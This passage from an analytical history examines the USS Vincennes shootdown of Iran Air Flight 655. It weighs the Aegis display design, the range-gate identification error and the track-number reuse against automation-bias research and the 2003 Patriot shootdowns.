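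At about 06:50 an operator used one of these labels to mark Flight 655 as an F-14. From then on, the screens showed the wrong identification in plain text, without the altitude that might have cast doubt on it. The map in front of Golf Whiskey, the officer advising Rogers on the air war, also represented the 20-mile-wide civil airway as a single line, slightly west of its true centre. Rogers took the aircraft's distance from the centreline as evidence that it was not an airliner, and the line did not show that three or four miles off centre was well inside the airway. But a better map might not have changed his mind, since he argued that the airliners he had watched before kept exactly to the centre.

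An officer who wanted the altitude had to look at the character read-out on his own console. For a selected aircraft, this listed the track number, identity, grid position, course, speed, altitude, identification signals, tracking quality, bearing and range. Nothing beside the altitude showed whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so the officer had to watch the number change or remember an earlier one.

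This complicates Crist's criticism that a quick look at the read-out would have shown Golf Whiskey the altitude increasing. The aircraft climbed from 12,370 feet at the start of 06:54 to 12,950 feet when the first missile left 22 seconds later, or about 26 feet a second. A single glance would have shown him the altitude but not whether it was rising. He would still have seen that something was wrong, because the tactical information coordinator, the petty officer who reported the descent, remembered giving 11,000 feet at 11 miles and 10,000 at 10. The true figures were well over 1,000 feet higher. Watching the read-out for several seconds would probably also have shown him that the aircraft was not descending.

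Golf Whiskey could therefore have made an easy check, though he had less than half a minute for it and was also handling the radio. The missing trend made the check slower and less conclusive than Crist implied, but not impossible.

The most common reply to the case against the display is that several men read the altitude correctly from similar consoles. The ship's air-warfare coordinator remembered about 9,000 feet and 360 to 380 knots at 06:52, and an air controller remembered 9,000 feet at 20 miles. Both recollections matched the recorded data. The operators who broadcast the radio warnings also gave correct altitudes. So the read-out was legible during a gun battle, with the ship heeling and books falling off the desks.

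These successes are weaker evidence than they appear, because most were readings of a single value, which the display supported well. Judging a trend was harder. The only man known to have raised the alarm because of a trend was the officer who saw the aircraft slowly rising and called "possible COMAIR". His example shows that a person could judge the trend with the information in the room, but not how many people would have managed it or how quickly.

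The air controller's testimony is also evidence against blaming the equipment too heavily. He correctly remembered the aircraft's altitude at 20 miles, but at 15 miles he remembered 7,700 feet when the computer recorded 11,000. The two readings were for the same aircraft and less than a minute apart, so a fixed feature of the display cannot by itself explain the difference. He may have been remembering a reading from after the strike.

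The display could have contributed more directly if the coordinator confused range with altitude, as Fogarty thought possible. The same small read-out showed both figures. When the airliner was 12 miles away, it was at 12,370 feet, so the range in miles and the altitude in thousands of feet were briefly almost the same number, around the time the reports went wrong. That makes a mix-up easier to imagine, but Fogarty offered no evidence on whether the layout encouraged one. If the coordinator instead called out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes, the fault lay in how the men spoke on the circuit.

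In either case, a "climbing" label beside the altitude would have given the coordinator or Golf Whiskey a chance to notice the contradiction, so its absence is best described as a missing safeguard. Nothing in the record suggests that the altitude alone led anyone to believe the aircraft was descending.

### How a signal from the airfield became the airliner's

The equipment more plausibly contributed to the mistaken Mode II reading. Besides his main console, the identification supervisor had a separate device for querying transponders, the remote control indicator. It accepted replies only from within a chosen band of distance, called the range gate. The Fogarty report describes how this arrangement could have led him to attribute a military signal to a civil aircraft.

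The supervisor selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas, which put the gate over the airfield. He kept the aircraft selected for almost 90 seconds. On his screen, its symbol moved out over the water, from 47 miles away at first detection to about 40 miles at 06:49. The gate did not move with the symbol, so he had to shift it by hand to keep querying the airliner. According to Fogarty's reconstruction, he did not. Any military aircraft on the ground that answered in Mode II would then have appeared on his indicator while the airliner was still selected.

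Such a signal from an aircraft parked at sea level would not normally reach a ship more than 40 miles away. But that morning the air over the Gulf formed a duct, a layer that traps radio waves and carries them beyond the horizon. The military's electronic warfare centre calculated from the ship's weather data that one duct reached up to about 485 feet and would have greatly extended detection ranges. Fogarty listed the C-130 transport, the F-4 and the F-14 as aircraft that could have sent the reply.

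Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that an operator might have misread an Iranian C-130's Mode I code 11 as Mode II code 1100. But the C-130 took off almost exactly when the Vincennes fired its missiles, about four minutes after the supervisor had announced an F-14. It could explain his announcement only if its transponder was already on before takeoff.

The main Aegis computer avoided this error. It attached an identification signal to an aircraft only after matching the two, and it held only Mode III for Flight 655. The supervisor's two displays should therefore have differed, and the difference might have warned him. But the indicator routinely picked up replies that the computer had not matched to any track, and those replies did not appear on the character read-out. An operator who knew this would have had little reason to think that a blank Mode II entry contradicted the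 indicator.

The coordinator tested the report by challenging the aircraft again and got only Mode III. The combat systems coordinator never saw a Mode II reply either, although an air controller and the ship's air-warfare coordinator said they had. The supervisor's memory of the timing is unreliable. He recalled getting the reading when the aircraft was at 9,000 feet, but it did not reach that altitude until about 06:52, after he had made his announcement.

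The range gate comes closer than anything else in the investigation to a display that caused an error. The reply was probably genuine but wrongly linked to the airliner, an easy mistake to make because the gate did not follow the selected aircraft. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make it do so. He also recommended a review of how the Navy trained operators to use the device, so he evidently thought better training might have prevented the error.

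The F-14 identification may not have begun with the equipment. If the first alert came from the signals intelligence room, as Fogarty thought likely, the supervisor was already listening for an F-14 when the code appeared, and the range gate strengthened an existing suspicion.

### Track number 4474

The most intricate version of the argument concerns the airliner's label in the computer. Ships in a group shared their radar pictures over a data link, on which each aircraft had a four-digit track number. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, the Naval Postgraduate School thesis that supported Rogers, set out how this number changed while the crew were watching the aircraft. Her account of the mechanism comes from Rogers himself, in a talk he gave in 1990 and interviews over the next two years. The Fogarty report independently confirms much of the sequence:

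1. At 06:47 the Vincennes gave Flight 655 the number 4474.
2. At 06:48 the Sides reported the same aircraft over the link as 4131. According to Rogers, this number came from outside the block assigned to the Sides.
3. Aegis recognised that both numbers meant one aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474.
4. At 06:51 a British warship, HMS Manchester, reported a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, 100 to 120 miles to the south-east, as 4474.
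5. At 06:52 one of the Vincennes's consoles called up 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft it found was 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots and just under 12,000 feet.
6. Forty seconds later, 4474 disappeared from the system.

Aegis made the change in the third step automatically, and Dotterway wrote that nothing alerted the operators to it. In Rogers's account, when the airliner was about 20 miles away, he asked what 4474 was doing, unaware that the airliner's number had changed. An operator typed the four digits instead of selecting the symbol on his screen. Selecting the symbol would have brought up the airliner whatever its number was, but typing the old number brought up an American A-6 attack aircraft. Rogers said the A-6 was descending and accelerating as it checked in with a radar plane from the carrier Forrestal. The crew then reported the A-6's movements as if they were the airliner's.

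Part of this idea fits the recorded figures well enough to be taken seriously. The speed recorded for 4474 was 448 knots, and crew members reported 445 to 450 for the airliner. The air tracker's mistaken memory of 12,000 feet at 25 miles may also have come from 4474, whose altitude was close to that figure. The console called up 4474 in the same minute that the airliner passed the 25-mile point.

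The other details fit less well. Two men who remembered 445 or 450 knots paired that speed with 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude as it fell after the strike and far from the altitude of track 4474. Rogers gave the other aircraft's speed as 459 knots and said it was descending. Fogarty's timeline lists its speed as 448 knots and records no descent, although five seconds of data might not have shown one.

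The coordinator's testimony is a greater problem for this explanation. He remembered the number changing to 4131 while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away, and at 06:51 he used the new number when he told the Forrestal that the contact was an F-14. So the coordinator, who was central to the descent reports, seems to have known which number was current. The old number, 4474, was also gone from the system by about 06:53:45 at the latest, roughly when Fogarty thought the altitudes on the circuit began to go wrong. A wrong reading from a minute earlier could still have influenced the men, but nobody could have been watching 4474 descend during the last half minute.

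Fogarty concluded that tracks had not been mixed up on the link, because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 at any time in question. This does not fully answer Rogers, whose account concerns the reuse of 4474 after the airliner had lost it. But since 4131 always referred to the airliner on the tapes, Fogarty's finding rules out the most direct way the computer could have confused the two aircraft.

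The five-second look at 4474 came from console FC-1, and neither the tapes nor the testimony connects what its operator read to the voice reports Rogers heard. Someone at the senior officers' consoles may also have typed the number, but nobody could extract the data from those consoles to check. Dotterway nevertheless concluded that the failure to tell two aircraft apart was the most significant cause of the shootdown. The figures cannot support so strong a conclusion, because a statistical match between remembered and recorded values does not show where a man got a number. Rogers told her that the track number was only one piece of the puzzle.

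The reuse of 4474 may well explain the false speed. If so, the interface caused the error, since the data were right but the track number changed without notice and led someone to the wrong aircraft. But the false speed was the less harmful of the two mistakes, and the track number does not explain the coordinator's reports of a descent in the last half minute.

### What the Navy proposed to change

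Crowe blamed Iran for the shootdown and defended Rogers, but he also criticized the displays more strongly than any other official. He and Carlucci had visited a replica of the Aegis control room at Wallops Island, Virginia, for a briefing and a partial reconstruction of the engagement. In his endorsement of the Fogarty report, he wrote that to their "inexperienced eyes" the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest.

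Crowe recommended "additional human engineering" on the Aegis displays, meaning design that suits the people who use them. He wanted the vital data on the large screens, so that the captain and his main assistants would not have to keep switching their attention between displays. He also asked the Navy to examine a way of marking an aircraft on those screens as "ascending" or "descending". Fogarty had asked only for the option of displaying altitude on the large screens. Crowe's proposal fit the events better, because it would have shown the trend to men who were not looking at a read-out.

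These proposals are consistent with Crowe's statement that Aegis had performed as designed, since the sensors were accurate and the designers had not planned for the wall display to show altitude. They are harder to reconcile with the official emphasis on stress. If officers under pressure could not easily find the decisive figure, stress and display design are parts of the same explanation, and it makes little sense to study stress without studying the display.

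Fogarty's recommendation focused more on the crew than on the display. He asked the Navy to study how stress affects crews on ships with highly sophisticated command systems, and to consider drawing up a psychological profile for those who serve on them. Crist added that battle simulations should measure human performance under peak load. The Navy later ran a research programme on tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS), which also tested redesigned displays. Such experiments can show whether a new display helps officers judge a simulated attack, but not whether the old display caused the false report of a descent on the Vincennes, because a better display can help people catch mistakes that the old one didn't cause.

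### Ding's case against the way the Navy bought software

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces the fault in the displays to the 1970s, when the RCA Corporation was developing Aegis for the Navy. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues against two established theories of accidents. One holds that complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other will inevitably fail in unforeseen ways. The other holds that well-trained organisations with a strong safety culture can prevent such failures. In Ding's view, both pay too little attention to the years before a military receives its software, when contractors and procurement officials make most of the decisions that affect safety.

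Ding mainly criticizes the "waterfall" model of development, in which developers write down all the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the system, finishing each stage before they begin the next. The people who will operate the system usually see it only near the end. Ding argues that this produces awkward displays and leaves developers unaware of how crews will use the software. By the time operators find a fault, changing the basic design is too expensive.

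Ding's most striking evidence about the Vincennes is his 2023 interview with Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer at RCA in the mid-1970s. Jaffe was one of the few people on the Aegis project who had used its forerunners in combat, on ships in the Vietnam War. He told Ding that he had pushed for an indicator of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, and that the argument ended with him screaming at his boss to listen or fire him.

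Jaffe also said that RCA consulted the Navy by writing a requirements document and sending it for review. The Navy's representatives responded in a single meeting that lasted a few hours. Jaffe thought it was hard to design a good interface this way. According to Ding, the military software standard that applied to Aegis also restricted how far designers and users could work together to revise the first specifications.

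A footnote in *Machine Failing* gives the RCA managers' objections to the indicator. They said that the display had little spare room and that more information might overwhelm the operators. They also pointed out that the radar's beam was wide vertically, which could distort any calculation of climb or descent. Jaffe considered some of these objections valid. His supervisor finally said that the Navy had never asked for such an indicator. Jaffe thought this was the root of the problem, because the senior officers who spoke for the Navy had not operated these systems.

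Ding gives too little attention to the objection about the radar beam. An indicator that sometimes showed a climbing airliner as descending would be worse than none, since a crew would be inclined to believe it. On 3 July the recorded altitude rose steadily, so an indicator would probably have been right about Flight 655. But the designers had to consider every aircraft the ship might track, and they had only 1970s computers to work with.

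The interview also supports Ding's theory less clearly than he suggests. In his theory, the waterfall model fails because experienced users speak up too late. But in the interview, a man with combat experience spoke up while the system was still being designed, and his managers overruled him. That looks more like a problem of who had the authority to set requirements. Ding can reply that RCA would have listened if serving operators had made the same request through the Navy. This is plausible, but it rests on one participant's memory of an argument from nearly fifty years ago.

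Ding also cites the General Accounting Office's report on weapons testing. Its investigators found that the Navy had tested Aegis at RCA's land site in Moorestown, New Jersey, which could not fire missiles. At the test ranges, crews could work out the direction, timing and type of threats in advance. The report appeared three weeks after the shootdown, but the investigators had done their interviews between September 1987 and March 1988, so Ding is right that hindsight is unlikely to have shaped their criticisms. The criticisms are good evidence that the Navy tested Aegis too gently, but only indirect evidence about the altitude display, because nobody can say whether harder tests would have revealed the display's problem or led the Navy to fix it.

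He also notes that the official investigation refers to Captain Rogers more than 70 times and never to RCA. This is a fair complaint about its scope. Fogarty and Crowe both proposed changes to the displays, but neither asked who had chosen the existing ones or why.

Ding quotes the journalist Eric Lerner, who wrote in 1989 that the operators had to compare readings from different moments and do the arithmetic in their heads, on paper or on a calculator. They needed to do this to find the rate of climb, but to see that an aircraft was climbing at all, they only had to notice that one altitude reading was higher than the last. This was still demanding for someone who was also watching gunboats, but less so than Lerner's description suggests.

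The effect of Jaffe's indicator would have depended heavily on where it appeared. Golf Whiskey did not check his read-out, and Rogers did not usually use his. Ding himself cites a Newsweek investigation in which a fellow officer said that the tactical officer was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen as a place for sticky notes. An arrow on the read-outs might have helped the coordinator who was making the reports, but it would have changed nothing for men who did not look at theirs. On the large screen, it would have shown "ascending" to the men who were being told that the aircraft was descending.

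The range gate may be better evidence for Ding's argument than the altitude display he concentrates on. A gate that stays behind when the selected aircraft moves is a predictable source of error, and an operator who tried the device near a busy airfield could well have found the problem before the design was final.

Ding leaves out another example from the tapes, which concerns commands rather than displays. Before the missiles could launch, the ship's air-warfare coordinator had to answer a prompt that read "SELECT WEAPON". Five times he pressed the buttons for "ENGAGE" or "ASSIGN", and each time the prompt came back. He pressed the right one, "STANDARD MISSILE", three seconds after Rogers had turned the firing key. Meanwhile, another operator pressed the button to request radar guidance for the missiles more than twenty times. It had no effect because the coordinator had not finished the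 authorisation.

The prompt was poor, since an officer in combat misunderstood it five times, though he had also not completed his qualification for the post. The confusion occupied the officer whose position should have provided a second check on the airliner's altitude, but it did not make the airliner look hostile. If he had known the sequence, he might have used the time to look at the read-out, or the ship might only have been ready to fire sooner.

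## From 1996: automation bias gets a name and the Vincennes becomes an example

Critics of the displays assumed that Aegis had the right data and showed it badly. In the 1990s, psychologists who studied airline cockpits gave the name "automation bias" to a different problem, in which an operator follows a machine that is wrong even though better information is available. The Vincennes came to be cited alongside clearer cases of automation bias, partly because of a paper that had started by criticizing the ship's displays. Aegis had the airliner's correct altitude and speed, so the case for automation bias has to rest mainly on how the crew identified the aircraft.

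### The experiments behind the term

In 1992, Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and her colleagues published an early experiment in which pilots in a simulator dealt with an engine fire. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that when an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, 75 per cent did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Among pilots using a traditional checklist, 25 per cent shut down the wrong engine.

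Mosier and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, wrote about the effect in a 1996 book chapter. In a 1998 study of airline pilots, they and their colleagues defined automation bias as errors that result from using "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A person makes a commission error by following a wrong prompt, and an omission error by missing a problem because the machine gave no prompt.

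Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, described an experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each student sat alone at a computer that simulated some of the work of flying. The main task was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. The students also had to watch a map and a set of gauges, and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered a red zone. Each student faced 100 of these events over eight trials, each lasting a little more than eight minutes.

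Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told them that the map and gauges were always reliable but that the aid was not completely reliable. The aid gave no prompt for six of the events and gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted for another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. The aid's wrong instructions had an even larger effect. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, 23 per cent followed all six, and only one student followed none.

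The aid was still useful. On the 88 events where it worked properly, students who had it responded correctly 83 times on average, against 72 for those without it, and they also did better over all 100 events. The experiment therefore shows that the mistakes of people using such aids are concentrated where the aid fails, not that people should work without them.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent, yet they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. They gave these estimates afterwards, so they may have trusted it more at the start. Even so, the result fits Mosier and Skitka's view that people follow prompts mainly to save effort better than the idea that people think machines are superior. Jovchevski and colleagues call these the "cognitive-heuristic" and "overtrust" accounts, and both still have supporters.

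Adding a second person doesn't seem to help much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone and found that the crews were just as likely to miss events the automation had not announced (omission errors) and to follow directives that other information contradicted (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

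Skitka's students were in a much simpler position than the crew of a warship. They knew in advance which instruments to believe, and they could easily see that an instruction was wrong by looking at the gauges. In a real accident, people may not know which source is reliable, and the evidence that the machine is wrong may be weak or slow to find.

Jovchevski and colleagues therefore make contradicting evidence part of the definition of automation bias. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction can show automation bias only if evidence available to him, such as his instrument readings, contradicts it. They also think errors caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside the definition. They distinguish a weak form, in which the operator never consults the contradicting evidence, from a strong form, in which he is aware of it and follows the machine anyway.

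### How the Vincennes entered the argument

Discussions of automation bias in aviation have used a different military shootdown of an airliner, that of a Korean Air Lines 747 in 1983. Its crew did follow automation that was taking them off course. They had set it up wrongly, did not check their progress by hand and flew into Soviet airspace.

Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the idea to military systems. Her 2004 paper *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* concerned software that helps people make urgent decisions. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, she defined the bias as disregarding or not searching for contradictory information when a person accepts a computer's solution as correct. They also cite her for their military example of the bias, the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down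 two friendly aircraft in 2003. Also in 2004, *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* discussed the ethics of interfaces for highly autonomous weapons.

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) also wrote that the Vincennes had shot down the airliner "due to a poorly designed weapons control computer interface". Her main evidence was that the interface did not show the rate of altitude change, so at this point she was making the familiar argument about displays.

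Cummings also wrote that the accident investigation had traced the cause to an inadequate and overly complex display. Fogarty recommended changes to the displays but did not name them as the cause. He attributed the false altitude to stress and expectation or to a confusion of range with altitude. Cummings cited Eric Lerner's 1989 article and a 1994 paper by M. J. van den Hoven for her account of the accident. Her reference list does not include the Navy's report.

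Cummings then described the Patriot shootdowns as a repeat of the same failure to design for human users. A few paragraphs later, she also cited the Vincennes and Patriot cases as examples of how "automated solutions and recommendations can be confusing or misleading", and so lead operators to make poor decisions.

That sentence changes the criticism of Aegis from a badly designed display, which made a climb hard to see, to a misleading recommendation. But Aegis did not identify what kind of aircraft Flight 655 was. In the endorsement published with the U.S. Department of Defense's report, Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do this, and that identifying the type of aircraft was still a matter for human judgment.

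Cummings then defined automation bias, but she supported the idea with a laboratory experiment, not with either shootdown. She did not call the Vincennes a case of automation bias, and it is not clear who first did. But she had just presented both shootdowns as examples of misleading recommendations, so a reader who then learned that people follow recommendations too readily could easily conclude that this had happened in the shootdowns.

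She also overstated the experiment's findings. Because 39 of 40 people had made at least one commission error, she wrote that they "almost always followed incorrect automated directives". Skitka's NASA report appears to describe the same experiment, and by its figures, participants followed about 65 per cent of the wrong directives.

Cummings's larger concern was that a computer can become a "moral buffer", letting people distance themselves from the harm they do and treat the machine as responsible. The Vincennes is a poor example of that too. Golf Whiskey, the officer who advised Rogers on the air war, attributed his mistake to trusting his colleagues, and Rogers accepted that the decision to fire was his own. Cummings hoped that greater accountability would help, since Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had found that people made fewer errors in a flight simulation when they had to justify their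 choices. But Rogers turned the firing key himself, so it's hard to see a lack of accountability as the main problem on the Vincennes.

Social loafing, another idea in Cummings's paper, comes closer to what happened. Psychologists have found that people put less effort into a task when they share it with a group, and Cummings suggested involving as few people as possible in each decision. The false altitude reached Rogers through a chain of people, and Golf Whiskey did not check it along the way. But social loafing does not describe the tactical information coordinator, who reported the descent and spoke up at every pause.

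### Altitude and speed

The altitude error on the Vincennes was nearly the reverse of what Skitka tested. The students in her experiment had correct instruments and an aid that was sometimes wrong. The coordinator's read-out was correct, but he either misreported the altitude or was misheard. Under either of Fogarty's explanations, no machine indicated to him that the aircraft was descending.

This is hard to classify as an omission error. Aegis raised no alarm when the spoken reports departed from its data, but it had no means of comparing the two, and the official account contains no evidence that anyone took the lack of an alarm as confirmation of a descent.

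Rogers's use of another sensor is also evidence against omission errors. He had held his fire at 20 miles because the sensors had detected no electronic emissions from the aircraft, and they still had not detected any when he fired. If he had relied more on the absence of emissions, he might have waited longer.

The false speed is a slightly better candidate for automation bias if it came from the reused track number 4474, because the operator who typed that number would have relied on a machine and reached a false conclusion. But the machine would have given him the correct speed for the aircraft he had asked about, so this would be an error caused by the interface rather than automation bias.

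### The Mode II reading

The identification of the aircraft is a much better case. The identification supervisor announced an F-14 after reading a Mode II code on his remote control indicator, although the command and decision system held only a Mode III code. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the indicator had picked up the Mode II code only once or possibly twice, but someone entered the aircraft into the system as an F-14.

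Crist thought this had created a "positive, authoritative identification". He wrote that from then on, Golf Whiskey and the men working under the ship's air-warfare coordinator, especially the tactical information coordinator, were convinced that the aircraft was an F-14. According to Crist, the Mode II signal never came back, but they still believed this.

Crist wrote this eight years before Mosier and Skitka's chapter, but it reads much like an account of a commission error. An electronic device gave the crew a brief cue that pointed to the wrong conclusion. A better source nearby did not support it, and the men stopped looking for alternatives. The supervisor would fit the weak form if he never compared the indicator with his main console. The coordinator looks more like the strong form, because he queried the aircraft again himself, got only Mode III, and still believed it was an F-14.

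Together, the objections to this reading are fairly strong. The indicator was probably not wrong. It seems to have displayed a real signal, which the supervisor attributed to the wrong aircraft because he had not moved the range gate. In Mosier's simulator, the checklist itself named the wrong engine. The indicator also did not name an aircraft type. The supervisor inferred "F-14" from the code "1100" because of intelligence that Iranian F-14s used it.

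The crew also neglected the more automated of their two sources. The command and decision system matched replies to aircraft automatically, and did so correctly for Flight 655, while the indicator left the matching to the supervisor. If the crew had deferred to the more automated system, they would have been right about the flight.

The contradicting evidence was also weaker than it looks in hindsight. The U.S. Department of Defense found that Iranian military aircraft used Modes I, II and III and sometimes followed commercial air routes, so an F-14 could have been sending Mode III. The main system showed no Mode II, which was a reason to doubt that code 1100 had come from this aircraft but did not rule out an F-14. Skitka's students, by contrast, could see from a single gauge that an instruction was wrong.

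The men could have been confident because they expected a fighter, even if they placed no special trust in the indicator. The findings list one F-14 patrol from Bandar Abbas on each of the eight days before the shootdown. On the last two days, the patrol began at 07:00 Greenwich time. Flight 655 took off at 06:47. If the crew knew these times, they would have expected a fighter to leave the airfield at about that moment. An American cruiser, the Halsey, had also warned away an Iranian F-14 the day before the shootdown.

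The crew's experience of radio warnings may have had the same effect. Between 2 June and 2 July, American ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. The figures partly reflect good judgment, because ships had little reason to challenge aircraft they had already recognized as airliners. But a crew issuing a warning would have learned to expect a military pilot at the other end.

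Golf Whiskey acknowledged that several of these influences had affected his judgment: the warning of an attack around 4 July, the arrival of F-14s at Bandar Abbas, an earlier sighting of an F-14 using code 1100, and an Iranian patrol plane to the north-west, which he thought might be guiding an attack. The indicator added to the reasons he already had for reaching the same conclusion.

Most of the men heard a colleague announce an F-14 over a voice circuit rather than following the indicator directly. Some may have believed him because his report came from a machine, but the record doesn't show whether they did or simply trusted a shipmate. Mosier's experiment could isolate the effect of automation because some of her pilots worked without the automated checklist. Nobody can compare the crew of the Vincennes with an identical crew that had the same intelligence warnings but no indicator.

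Automation bias may therefore describe the error of the supervisor, who seems to have accepted an electronic cue without confirming which aircraft had sent it. The workload exception might apply to him, since he had little time and the ship was in a gun battle, although checking his main console was a normal part of his job. Automation bias fits the rest of the crew less well. It seems more accurate to say that the supervisor misattributed a real signal and the crew then held on to the identification too firmly. If so, trust in the machine may have contributed to the error without being its main cause.

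### Labels typed by hand

The large screen display could also have made the identification seem more authoritative. An operator had typed the label "F-14" onto the display, which could also show the aircraft's accurately measured position, course and speed. An officer who looked up would have seen a colleague's mistaken opinion in the same place as correct machine data. The 24-character limit left little space to record who had typed the label or on what evidence.

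This could mislead people much as Mosier and Skitka described. An officer might accept "F-14" because it appeared on the system's main display, although the read-out on his own console gave him reasons to doubt it. The automation would have made a human guess look like a measurement, even though it added no false information itself. A designer could reduce the danger by displaying typed labels differently from measured values.

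It is much less clear that anyone on the Vincennes was misled this way. The officers worked with the display regularly and presumably knew that operators typed the labels. Many had already heard the supervisor's announcement. Rogers had his own display set to show the gunboats and heard about the F-14 from Golf Whiskey, so at most the label reinforced his belief.

The task force commander also accepted the identification, though he could not see the ship's screens. When Rogers told him that he meant to fire on an F-14, the commander agreed, but told him to warn the aircraft first. The commander's flagship, the Coronado, had a terminal for displaying tracks from the other ships, but its data link was not working, so he had no computer display or radar picture to check the report against.

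The operator who entered the airliner's first label by hand, "unknown assumed enemy", was following the standing order on tracks from Iran. He applied a fixed rule, as a simple program could have done, so the label did not reflect his own judgment of the aircraft.

The label therefore gave no evidence about whether Flight 655 was a fighter or an airliner. Civil airlines had ten flights scheduled from Bandar Abbas that day, and under the order each would have started with the same label as an F-14.

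An officer could forget this and read "assumed enemy" as a finding. Crowe came close to doing so when he argued that the label would have obliged Rogers to treat the aircraft as a threat even without the F-14 identification. But that officer would be confusing a policy with evidence, which a crew could also do with a paper chart. The mistake would show too much deference to a Navy rule rather than to an automated system.

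### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the Patriot cases, the machine did give wrong answers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Army's Patriot system shot down a British Tornado and then an American F-18, killing three airmen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both events. John Hawley, a psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the system on and off since the late 1970s, and after the shootdowns he led the Army's internal efforts to improve the vigilance of Patriot operators.

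Patriot classifies the objects on its radar, which Aegis did not do for Flight 655. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, the engineers adapted the rules for the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked in lower airspace, full of friendly aircraft and objects that were hard to identify, and Hawley thought the rules were too "brittle" for it, meaning unreliable in unusual cases.

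Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew fired, as the rules allowed in self-defence. Hawley wrote that they had done what the Army had trained them to do, in units whose commanders wrongly believed the system was highly reliable. An Army board of inquiry criticized training that emphasized "rote drills" over critical thinking. Cummings added that operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution and that their displays were confusing and often incorrect.

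This matches the definition of automation bias much more closely than anything on the Vincennes does. The computer misidentified the aircraft and presented the error in a form that called for immediate action, and the operators acted on it. Hawley counted excessive trust in the automation as a major contributor to both shootdowns.

Even in the Tornado case, there is some doubt about what evidence the crew had that the system was wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues write that the operators complied with the system although they had noticed that some of its displays were incorrect. Those errors were a general reason for suspicion, but they did not show that the apparent missile was an aircraft. If the operators had ten seconds and no independent information, their error might fall outside Jovchevski and colleagues' own definition. Hawley's judgment deserves weight because he knew the system well,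 but he also had a stake in it, since he had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper and the shootdowns appeared to prove him right.

The F-18 case is more complicated. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept the launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing. The system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of radar interference. A tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the units to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the units were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for the nonexistent target and found the F-18.

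The director believed the false track enough to get ready for it, a limited form of reliance on the machine, but he had not decided to fire. He either did not know which mode the units were in or forgot what his order would do in that mode. The Army board recommended a reprimand because it thought he had enough information to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight and doubted that the crew even knew they had shot at an aircraft.

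The table compares the cases with Skitka's experiment.

| Case | What the machine provided | What people did | Evidence against the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka's experiment | Wrong instructions on 6 of 100 events | Followed about two-thirds of them | Instruments they knew to be accurate |
| Vincennes, altitude | The correct altitude | Reported or understood a descent | The machine's own figure |
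| Vincennes, Mode II | A probably genuine signal from another aircraft | Attributed it to the airliner and inferred an F-14 | Only Mode III on the main system, which an F-14 could also send |
| Patriot, Tornado | A wrong classification as a missile | Fired in self-defence | Known faults in the displays; little about this track |
| Patriot, F-18 | A false missile track | Readied the launchers, which then fired automatically | Disputed between Hawley and the Army board |

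Cummings reasonably compared the Vincennes with Patriot, since both crews worked under severe time pressure with complicated displays and destroyed aircraft that were no threat to them. But her remark about misleading "solutions and recommendations" applies only to Patriot. Later authors have not always grouped the two together. Jovchevski and colleagues use Patriot as their main military example of automation bias, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis in a case study.

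The difference matters for training. According to Hawley, the Army began teaching Patriot trainees after 2003 to query the system and to confirm or reject its classifications. The same habit could have helped the identification supervisor on the Vincennes, who needed to ask where the Mode II signal had come from. It would not have corrected the altitude reports, because Golf Whiskey needed to doubt his colleagues and believe the computer. A course that taught him only to distrust automation could have made him less likely to check his read-out.

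## From 2009: the crew as a nominal check on an automated weapon

Cummings had set the Vincennes beside the Patriot shootdowns as examples of misleading advice from a machine. In 2009 the political scientist P. W. Singer linked the two cases more closely in his book *Wired for War* and in articles based on it. In his account, Aegis had in effect decided that the airliner was an enemy, and the crew had let that decision stand. The Vincennes then became an example in the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics argue that a person "in the loop" may be only a nominal check, whose approval is formally required but who lacks the time, information or standing to refuse.

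The shootdown supports a version of this argument, but the man who best fits the description of a nominal check was an admiral on another ship, and he was approving a report from fellow officers.

### Singer's account and its spread

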